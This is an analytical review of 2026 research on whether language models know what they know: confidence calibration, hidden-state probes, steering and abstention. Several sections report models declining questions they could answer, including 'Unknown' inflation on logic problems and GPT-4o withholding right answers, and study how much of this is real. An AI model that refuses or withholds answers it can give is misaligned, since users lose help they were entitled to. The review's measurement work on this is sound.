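d′ = z(share of right answers given) − z(share of wrong answers given)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the threshold of 0.75, d′ is 0.75 − (−0.75) = 1.5. For the threshold of 2, it is −0.5 − (−2), which is also 1.5.

Two commercial models, both since superseded, show the same contrast. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. GPT-5.2 had a d′ of 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.95, so they were about equally good at telling what they knew from what they didn't. But the published rates imply that Claude denied knowing roughly 16% of the answers it got right, compared with roughly 5% for GPT-5.2.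 Claude therefore showed more apparent KK failures because it had a higher threshold for claiming to know, not because its self-knowledge was worse.

When Claude said it did not know an answer, it still got the question right 82% of the time, which guessing can hardly explain on open-ended trivia. But the rate was 96% when Claude said it did know, so its denials carried some information. In their main test, Park and colleagues used only one wording to ask Claude whether it knew, and it might not have denied knowing the same answers if asked differently.

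### Why meta-d′ does not suit open-ended questions

Knowing more about a subject may also make it easier for a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists often account for this with a measure called meta-d′. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied it to two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was missing a "the".

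In such a task, d′ measures how well the model tells the two kinds of sentence apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1 if the ratings use all the information behind the choice, and lower if some of it is lost. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all scored between 0.5 and 1 on each of three tasks. GPT-5's d′ for the missing "the" was more than twice that of either of the others, but the differences in the ratio were too small to show whether it was also better at judging its own choices.

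A question such as "When did Elizabeth I die?" does not offer two alternatives, so there is no such d′ to put in the ratio. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that researchers who treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness. The ratio is then close to 1 for any model, and any departure from 1 reflects the shape of the confidence distributions. Cacioli used this ratio in an earlier version of the paper and later withdrew it.

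### How a scoring error changed a result

In place of meta-d′, Cacioli uses a measure from information theory:

metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) ÷ H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before anyone looks at the confidence, and I is how much the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The measure is 0 if the confidence is useless and 1 if it always reveals whether the answer is right.

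Four open models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven sampling temperatures, which control how random the replies are, producing 224,000 answers. The confidence signal was the average log-probability of each answer's tokens, so the models did not have to state their confidence. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was. The July 2026 version withdraws this conclusion because the scoring program often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence, and some models wrote longer replies than others. The program missed 53% of the answers that human judges marked right for one model and 26% for another.

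The table shows the results on one set of trivia questions before and after the correction.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Information before | Information after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

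Mistral fell from first place to third on metacognitive information. The rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 and disappeared on a second set of questions. With only four models, chance would produce a correlation of −0.80 or stronger about one time in six. The corrected scoring program is still imperfect, as human judges found that 18.4% of the answers it rejected were right.

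The error matters because studies of KK failures depend on knowing which answers are right. Mistral's confidence may have looked informative partly because it predicted which answers were short enough for the program to recognise.

After the correction, models still differed in how useful their confidence was. When Cacioli kept only the most confident half of the answers, accuracy rose by 26 percentage points for the base Llama model but by only 17 for Gemma. Raising the temperature made all four models less accurate, but for three it hardly changed how informative their confidence was. Cacioli describes this signal as a measure of fluency and warns that a high score does not mean a model knows that it knows in any deep sense.

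### A signal that stated confidence does not follow

Models usually express their confidence to users in words or numbers, which may not match their internal signals. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for both stated confidence and internal signals in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked only for an answer, another asked only how confident the model was that it could answer correctly, and a third asked for both.

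Miao and Ungar put each question to a model 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at r = 0.80 after they grouped questions with similar accuracy, which removes some noise. On new questions, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence.

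Each linear probe corresponds to a direction in the space of possible hidden states. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity of the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so they were nearly perpendicular. When Miao and Ungar removed ten directions related to accuracy from the hidden states, the second probe still predicted stated confidence almost as well. They conclude that the models have the information needed to report their confidence accurately but fail to use it.

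The two signals were still somewhat related. In most layers, the best-matched combinations of the accuracy and confidence directions had correlations of 0.23 to 0.36. It is unclear how much of the accuracy signal reflects self-knowledge and how much reflects question difficulty, because Miao and Ungar did not compare their probe with a classifier given only the question.

They also used the probe to correct the models' reports. For each question, they pushed the hidden states along the direction for stated confidence until the model reported roughly the number that the probe predicted. On mathematics problems, this reduced Mistral's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. The result shows that researchers can control what the model reports, but not that the model had access to the estimate, because the researchers extracted it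 with the probe and put it back in.

The third prompt told the model to state its confidence first and then solve the problem. Using a different way of finding the directions, Miao and Ungar measured a similarity as low as −0.63 with this prompt, compared with up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the model had not yet written any reasoning when it stated its confidence. The instruction to do both must have made the difference, which suggests that the relation between the two signals depends heavily on the prompt.

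### Where the stated number comes from

When a user asks for a confidence rating, a model might make one up on the spot or retrieve an assessment it has already made. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence.

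They focused on the hidden state at the line break just after the answer. A model processes text from left to right, so the later request for a rating cannot affect this state. If the state still determines the rating, the model must have assessed its answer before the request.

In one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original state at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence. In another experiment, they took this state from a low-confidence question and put it into a high-confidence one, and the model's confidence rating fell although the question and answer had not changed. Making the same changes one token later had no such effect.

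They also blocked the model's attention to particular parts of the text when it produced the rating. With a short prompt, blocking the line break changed the rating's first token in about 21% of cases. Blocking the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant position. The model therefore seems to assess an answer as soon as it has processed it, store the result at the line break and retrieve it when asked for a rating.

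The stored assessment contains information beyond the answer's probability. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the assessment as a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. This is evidence against the view that the model invents its stated confidence on request. But it does not show that the model is judging its own knowledge, since anyone reading the question and answer could also judge how well they fit.

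### Confidence in an answer or readiness to commit to it

The stored assessment may also be about something other than the answer's correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model was given its answer again and chose whether to send it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". The models had no information about this choice when they gave their ratings.

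Kumaran measured how well the ratings predicted each outcome:

gap = AUROC for the choice to commit − AUROC for correctness

Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence ratings were much better at predicting whether a model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was right, with an average gap of 0.16. For token probabilities, the gap was close to zero.

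If confidence ratings predict a model's decisions better than they predict correctness, that gap does not by itself show that the ratings measure commitment. In the worked example, a model answers whenever its confidence is above a threshold of 0.75. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.86. The gap is 0.14, even though the model's confidence reflects only its evidence and some noise.

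Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing from the ratings whatever the token probabilities can predict. In the four models that did not reason before answering, what remained still predicted the choice to commit (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran concludes that the ratings contain a separate component related to commitment.

But the same numbers could also arise if a model misjudges some of its answers and bases both its rating and its later choice on that misjudgment. After controlling for token probabilities, which account for the real evidence, the rest of the rating would be mostly error. That error would predict the choice, because the model acts on it, but not correctness. The analysis shows that ratings and choices share something that has little to do with being right, but not whether it is a readiness to commit or a mistaken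 belief about the answer.

The hidden states show the same pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. Before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal appeared once the model had settled on an answer. Pushing the hidden states along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. A separate four-phase experiment examines more closely how confidence affects abstention.

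If a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, then low confidence in a right answer is weak evidence of a KK failure. The model may resemble Ambardekar's Saraswati, who has enough evidence to know but is reluctant to rely on it. If the model gives a low rating because it mistakenly judges that its answer is probably wrong, the case is closer to Radford's Jean.

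### How much of the gap comes from the measurement

Several studies agree with Miao and Ungar that models carry information about their accuracy that they do not report. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained probes on five open models. The best probes had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.15 higher than the models' stated confidence, depending on the subject and on whether the model had already answered.

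In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that probes of a model's hidden state were better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. They trained the probes on answers to 10,000 trivia questions, using the hidden state between the model's reasoning and its answer. On a different set of questions, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.529 and an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.014 and 0.913 for the probe.

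Some of this advantage comes from the probe's training on thousands of graded answers, which taught it how often the model is right. The model stated its confidence without any such feedback. Feedback about the overall success rate could improve the model's calibration without helping it distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it could not explain the difference in AUROC.

Xi and colleagues also found that the probe was much better at telling which questions the model could answer than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question, where its AUROC was only 0.650. The first ability is closer to second-order knowledge, but it is also easier to confuse with a sense of how difficult a question is.

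The confidence scale can create a gap too. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For every model, three numbers accounted for at least 78% of the ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at exactly 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of its answers to those questions were right.

The worked example shows how much information such habits can hide. Suppose the model with an AUROC of 0.86 reports only "high" or "low" confidence. If it says "high" above 0.75, the AUROC of its reports is 0.77, counting ties as half. If it says "high" only above 2, the AUROC is 0.64. A probe that recovered the full signal would score 0.08 or 0.21 higher than these reports, even though the model's self-knowledge is the same in both cases. Kale found differences of a similar size. AUROC is therefore independent of the threshold only if researchers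 can see the graded signal behind the reports.

Dai and Wang found that a confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100 for every model they tested. GPT-5.2's ratio of meta-d′ to d′ rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 0.82 to 0.89. However, they calculated meta-d′ and d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness, the procedure Cacioli criticises. Their data on repeated numbers do not depend on this ratio and are stronger evidence that the scale matters.

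*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tests most directly whether stated confidence is stable. Five Qwen2.5 models gave their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and by choosing whether to answer or pass, where a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. If the three formats measured the same thing, they should have ranked the questions similarly. Ghosh and colleagues had set a minimum correlation of 0.60 between formats, but the actual correlations were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07.

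The models' stated confidence also conflicted with their choices. A model that is 90% sure of an answer can expect to gain 0.7 points by giving it (0.9 − 2 × 0.1). Yet the models passed 27% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. At least one of the two replies was a poor guide to what the model could do, so a single denial in one format is weak evidence about second-order knowledge. These are small models, and larger ones may be more consistent.

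Ghosh and colleagues found that internal signals also need checking against simple baselines. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question consistently, though not necessarily correctly. At the first layer where the probes worked well, a classifier that used only the question's word counts did at least as well in 9 of 11 tests on factual questions. In deeper layers, the best probes had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the word-count classifier, so the hidden states contained information beyond the word counts.

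A probe can also detect an error in the text a model is reading without predicting whether the model's final answer will be right. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems. Probes detected the error with an AUROC above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting whether it would lead the model to a wrong final answer.

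Neither side of the dispute fully explains the gap between internal and stated confidence. Coarse scales, inconsistent formats and the probes' extra training account for part of it. But Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers, which requires no probe. On the same 842 questions, agreement was twice as good as stated confidence at sorting answers into more and less accurate groups. The sampled answers therefore contained information about accuracy that the models' stated confidence left out.

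### Whether training reveals self-knowledge or creates it

If models have self-knowledge that they fail to report, a little training might teach them to report it. Park and colleagues gave a model two points if it answered a question correctly and said it knew the answer, and no points if it answered incorrectly but said it knew. It got one point for saying it did not know, whether its answer was right or wrong. They made many slightly altered copies of the model, scored each one, and moved the model's parameters towards those of the copies that scored best.

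The method raised the d′ of Gemma 3 4B from 0.04 to 0.92 and that of Qwen2.5 1.5B from 0.20 to 0.93. Some models also became more accurate, which complicates the comparison, but Qwen2.5 1.5B did not, so its improvement came from better reports about roughly the same level of knowledge. The reports also improved under a prompt that was absent from training and let the model reply "I don't know" instead of answering.

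Park and colleagues tested whether the training had merely taught the model which trivia topics were easy. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52%, but its d′ was only 0.20. After they trained it to report its knowledge of ordinary trivia, its d′ for the invented events rose to 0.65, although it had never practised reporting on them.

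This is good evidence that the training connected the model's reports to information it already had, since ordinary trivia could not have taught it which invented facts it knew. But that information may have been fairly simple. If the test included both halves of the set, the model could have done well by recognising the questions it had seen before. That would be a crude form of self-knowledge, like that of a student who expects to know an answer because the question looks familiar.

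Xi and colleagues trained models to state the scores that their probe produced. This reduced the average calibration error of Qwen3-14B on unfamiliar question sets from 0.542 to 0.113. Training on the model's measured accuracy on each question gave worse calibration, even though measured accuracy was a better estimate of how often the model was right. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to report the probe's score because it contains only what the hidden states encode, while measured accuracy also varies for reasons that a model could only memorise.

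That explanation supports the view that training reveals existing information. But the training used the base version of the model, while the probe used hidden states from the reasoning version, so the improved reports and the internal signal did not come from quite the same model.

A model may not have known that it knew something before training, even if the training revealed information that was already in the model. That information may have had no effect on the model's reports until training connected the two. In that case, training created the second-order knowledge, and the original model would still be a candidate for a KK failure, provided it knew the facts in question.

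### Predicting one's own success better than another model can

A trained model could predict its own success by estimating how hard questions are in general, and another model should be able to do that just as well. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter standard, under which a model has privileged access to its own state only if it can report on that state better than another model with the same outside information.

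*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) applies such a test to correctness by having models predict whether their own answers and those of other models are right. Across all pairings, models had no consistent advantage in predicting their own success. To check whether training had hidden an advantage, the study also compared five models as predictors without training them for the task, and again found none.

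Tests of whether models can predict their own behaviour, as opposed to their accuracy, have given conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's reply. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other could predict its own. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped outside models predict that behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, even when the models in those families were stronger. Some of the explaining models may have benefited from seeing their own reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before they answer.

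A model that uses its own state can still produce a negative result in these tests, because two models that know mostly the same facts can each predict the other's success from their own knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues accounted for this overlap and found a small advantage for a model's own hidden states. However, they used probes, so their result does not show that the models could have reported this information.

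Second-order knowledge does not have to be private either. A student who has passed every test on the dates of the English monarchs may know from this that she knows them, and her teacher may know it equally well. On a reliabilist view, a model could also know that it knows something by judging how well known the topic is, as long as this method is reliable. The method would fail for obscure facts that the model happened to learn. A model with no better source of information about itself would tend to deny knowing these facts, so a search for KK failures could start with them.

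## Abstention from questions the model can answer

When a model declines a question, an experimenter can ask it again without the option to decline and check whether it answers correctly. Two recent studies compare models' answers with and without this option. Ling and colleagues attribute much of the abstention to the format of the question, while *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) finds that abstention depends on the model's internal confidence.

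### Adding "Unknown" to logic problems

Ling and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic problems, half from a computer-generated set called FLD and half from FOLIO, which people wrote. Each problem lists some facts and asks whether a conclusion is true or false, and the facts are always enough to determine the answer. A partner company ran the models on its own servers, and Ling and colleagues warn that these versions perform very differently from the public ones.

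When the prompt offered "Unknown" as a third answer, the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points, from about 79% to just under 60%. Ling and colleagues call this abstention inflation. Of the problems a model declined, it declined 66% again on all three further attempts. Models abstained more on problems with longer proofs. In the Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good replies to requests, made the two smaller models abstain more but had little effect on the two larger ones.

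Replacing "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues infer that the extra option causes the abstention, whatever word it contains. But the prompt still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", so a model that judged it undetermined had only "Cerulean" left to choose. One model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". To show that the presence of a third option is enough to cause abstention, the researchers would have to remove "undetermined" from the instruction.

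Adding an "Unknown" option to four-option exam questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and the models chose it on 0.2% to 7.4% of questions, depending on the model and the exam. The exams were not all easy, since GPT-5.4-nano got only 50.6% of the questions in one set right, yet it chose "Unknown" for just 5.6% of them when that option was available. Labelling the answers to the logic problems as A, B and C also made little difference.

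Two other differences could explain the contrast. First, the instruction for exam questions did not mention an undetermined verdict and only listed "E. Unknown" after the other options. Second, "Unknown" can be the correct answer to a logic problem if the facts leave the conclusion open, while an exam question normally has a right answer among the other options. A model that fails to find a proof in a logic problem can easily conclude that none exists. Ling and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

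A model that wrongly chooses "Unknown" on a logic problem has made a false claim about the facts, which is a first-order error. It has not necessarily denied knowing something. This may be why the models, when asked to explain their choice, almost always attributed it to the problem. They had some ability to recognise problems whose facts leave the conclusion open. They chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of these and 34.5% of the others, which gives a d′ of about 1.4.

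### Correcting for guesses

Ling and colleagues say that the models abstained on problems they could answer. But the 66% that the models got right once "Unknown" was no longer an option implies that they knew only about 32% of the answers. This estimate uses the standard correction for guessing, which assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random:

share known = (accuracy − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

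Ling and colleagues make this calculation in an appendix and call the result a strict lower bound. It would be too low if the models were firmly wrong about some problems. But it could be too high, since a model that leaned slightly towards the right answer on every problem could score 66% without knowing any of the answers. The estimate ranges from 5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD to 67% for the best combination of model and problem set.

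The second attempt may have helped too. The models had access to their earlier reasoning, and the new prompt told them to pay more attention and assured them that the problem could be "reasoned out". Some of the 66% may be problems the models could solve only with a second try.

The original results allow another estimate that does not depend on a second attempt. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the correction for guessing gives the share it knows. If it then chooses "Unknown" whenever it would otherwise have guessed, its accuracy should fall to exactly that share.

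| Model and problem set | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Share known after correction | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.8% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 74.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
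| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

In all six rows, accuracy when models could answer "Unknown" is within four points of the share of answers they probably knew. Most of the 19.8-point drop could therefore come from models that stopped guessing. Ling and colleagues describe GPT-5.4-nano's results on FLD as the clearest case against genuine uncertainty, because the model declined more problems than it had previously answered correctly. But it probably knew only about 24% of the answers, and it still got 23% right when it could abstain.

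The models still guessed sometimes, since about 6% of their replies were wrong. About 57% of the answers that "Unknown" replaced had been right, which suggests that the models knew about 15% of them after correcting for guessing. This estimate compares totals and does not follow individual problems. Together, the two estimates suggest that between about a seventh and a third of the refusals withheld an answer that the model could work out.

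The format still matters, partly because it discourages abstention on exam questions. Corrected for guessing among four options, GPT-5.4-nano's score on its hardest exam set was about 34%. It could have chosen "Unknown" for the other 66% of questions but rarely did. When it could not answer, it usually declined on logic problems but usually guessed on exam questions.

### Whether the right answer was there and then lost

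Ling and colleagues also argue that the models often reach the right answer internally, but their later layers then override it with "Unknown". Their first evidence is the reasoning the models wrote before answering. A separate small model classified each piece of reasoning as supporting the conclusion, contradicting it or doing neither. Across all problems, it failed to find the correct verdict in 34.4% of cases without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% with it. The reasoning thus seemed to change much less than the answers.

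On the problems that the models declined, however, their reasoning pointed to the correct verdict in 40.6% of cases, to the opposite one in 37.4% and to neither in the rest. When it pointed to either verdict, it was right 52% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Without the "Unknown" option, the figure for the same problems was 58%, so the option seems to have affected the reasoning as well as the final answer.

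Their examples also suggest that the models sometimes failed to find the answer. In one, GPT-5.4-nano proved in five steps that "Kendra is presidential" when it had to choose between true and false. When it could also answer "Unknown", it noted that no fact directly stated a step it needed and gave up without trying to derive that step.

Another problem asks whether Jack is a thing and an iPhone. The facts imply that Jack is human and say that he is either a human or a phone. If "or" means that he can't be both, he is not an iPhone, so the answer is false. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned only that the facts don't require Jack to be an iPhone, and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues count this as reasoning that found the right answer. But showing that Jack need not be an iPhone doesn't show that he is not one, so "Uncertain" was a reasonable conclusion from the model's steps.

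The second piece of evidence comes from the logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. Ling and colleagues applied it to three versions of a small open model, Olmo-3-7B. Adding the "Unknown" option raised the score for that word mainly in the last 8 of 33 layers. The increase was largest in the instruction-tuned version, at 22 times the increase in a version trained only with reinforcement learning after its initial training.

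However, the prompt without the option never mentioned "Unknown" as a possible answer. Adding any word to the list of permitted answers would probably raise that word's score, and a model may well determine its next token only in its last layers. The score for "Unknown" was also nearly the same on problems the model declined as on problems it got wrong without the option. Ling and colleagues did not look for the correct verdict in the middle layers, and say its presence there is only an inference. The results fit equally well with a model that found no proof and one that found a proof and discarded it.

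### Measuring confidence before a model can abstain

Kumaran and colleagues ran a four-phase experiment using factual questions with four options. In the first phase, models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, calibrated it on 1,000 other questions, and separately asked each model to rate its confidence in words. The option to abstain could not have influenced these measurements because the models did not have it yet.

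In the second phase, models answered the same 1,000 questions but could also abstain by choosing a fifth option. GPT-4o had answered 63.7% correctly in the first phase. It now answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. An increase of ten percentage points in its confidence in its original answer lowered the chance of abstention by about 12 points.

Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, which they call its implicit threshold. GPT-4o shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose, and the exact threshold depends on the statistical model used. The 77% estimate comes from a statistical model that also includes question difficulty. The published coefficients for confidence alone give a threshold of about 56% (2.746 ÷ 4.871).

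Whatever its exact value, the threshold partly reflects the prompt. GPT-4o's prompt included the statements "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and "It's better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer. A model that follows such a warning may abstain because the question could be a trick, even if it rates one option as likely to be right.

Confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant information on Wikipedia did, but it left most of the variation unexplained. GPT-4o's confidence scored 0.106 on a scale from 0 (the predictor adds nothing) to 1 (it predicts every choice perfectly).

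### How many right answers the models withheld

The paper reports only totals for GPT-4o, not which answers it withheld, so the share of withheld answers that were right has to be estimated. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of all questions in the first phase and 30.0% in the second, when it withheld 56.6% of its answers. If it was right about as often in the first phase as in the second on the questions it answered in the second, then it withheld right answers to about 33.7% of all questions, which is about 60% of the answers it withheld. This assumption is approximate, because GPT-4o's preferred answer changed on 18% of questions. An error of 20 questions out of 1,000 would change the 60% estimate by about 3.5 percentage points.

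Some of these answers would have been lucky guesses. Each question had one right answer and three wrong ones: one similar to the right answer, one less similar and one unrelated. For instance, a question about who received an engineering award listed "Golden Gate" as an option. A model that can rule out two wrong options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, while one that can rule out none has a 25% chance. The table corrects for guessing in both cases.

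| Model | Right without the option | Abstained | Right when it answered | Withheld answers that would be right | Known, guessing between two | Known, guessing among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69% | 60% | 19% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 77% | 66% | 31% | 54% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71% | 59% | 17% | 45% |

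GPT-4o therefore knew between 19% and 46% of the answers it withheld. When it was wrong, it most often chose the similar wrong answer, which suggests that it could usually rule out some options and that the true figure is closer to 19%. The correction for guessing has the same weakness here as with the logic problems, because it counts a slight preference for the right answer on many questions as full knowledge of a smaller number.

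About 60% of the answers GPT-4o withheld were right, compared with 69% of those it gave. On the same assumption, it gave 47% of its right answers and 37% of its wrong ones, for a d′ of only about 0.26. Its token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.75, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.94 if confidence is normally distributed. GPT-4o's computations therefore contained much more information about which answers were right than its decisions to abstain reflected.

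### Changing a model's confidence directly

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence causally affects how often it abstains. They used steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's hidden states as it runs. They calculated these numbers from the difference between Gemma 3 27B's hidden states on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which it had answered correctly. They then steered the model on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

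This shows that a pattern in Gemma's hidden states affects abstention, but not that the pattern represents confidence in an answer. Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the "low-confidence" questions were partly ones on which Gemma was already close to abstaining. They estimate that a shift in confidence accounts for 67% of the effect, but that shift includes the change in the probability of abstaining, which is nearly the same as the outcome they wanted to explain. A steering direction taken from the first phase, when abstention was not an option, would provide a cleaner test.

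Steering Gemma from one extreme to the other raised the share of questions it answered from 33.5% to 93% and lowered its accuracy on the ones it answered from 59.2% to 53.7%. The additional answers must therefore have been right about 51% of the time. Gemma had withheld many right answers, but at that accuracy, many of them could have come from choosing between the two most plausible options.

A further analysis found that Gemma's hidden states before it answered in the first phase predicted whether it would abstain in the second, even after the researchers accounted for its token probabilities and stated confidence (AUROC 0.77). The researchers do not know what additional information the hidden states contain. It doesn't seem to be about whether the answer is correct, because a probe for correctness added nothing to the two confidence measures (0.51).

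### Telling a model when to abstain

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not follow it precisely. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered every question at that threshold.

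The wording of the instruction also affected how often models abstained. Given the instruction that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The finding that confidence guides abstention therefore comes from models and prompts that produced enough abstention to study.

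In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models newer than GPT-4o on 194 questions from Arctic research, each with four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". When one of the answers was right, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while three Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Newer models can therefore also abstain often, including on four-option questions.

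Wilcox and colleagues then replaced the right answer with a wrong one. A model that knew the right answer should notice that it was missing and abstain, but abstention rose by an average of only 5 points. Only the two largest increases, for ChatGPT Astra (11 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points), were statistically significant. Judging from the published scores, when a question had a right answer and Astra chose to respond, it was right about nine times out of ten. This is consistent with a cautious model that answers only when its confidence is high. But Wilcox and colleagues never removed the option to abstain, so it is unclear how many of the withheld answers would have been right.

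### Penalties for wrong answers

A stated penalty should also affect when a model abstains. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − λ(1 − p). This is positive only if p is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ), so the model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident when the penalty is 1, and more than about 99% confident when the penalty is 100.

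In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven leading models of the time that wrong answers would be penalized, with penalties ranging from 1 to 100. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of school mathematics, medical and graduate science questions, and still got more than 10% of their answers wrong. Models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment abstained far more often than this when given a mild warning to be careful, although the models and questions were different.

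Moon's experiment with small open models separates the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of the stakes. With the added line that had raised abstention to 91%, increasing the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points.

Moon's questions were open-ended, so models could rarely guess the answers. When told never to abstain, the models answered between 35% and 61% correctly. With the added line, they answered only about 9% of questions on average, so they must have withheld right answers to at least a quarter of all questions (35 − 9 = 26). This is better evidence that models withhold knowledge than the true-or-false results, but the effect of the added line still points to an elicitation artifact rather than to KK failures.

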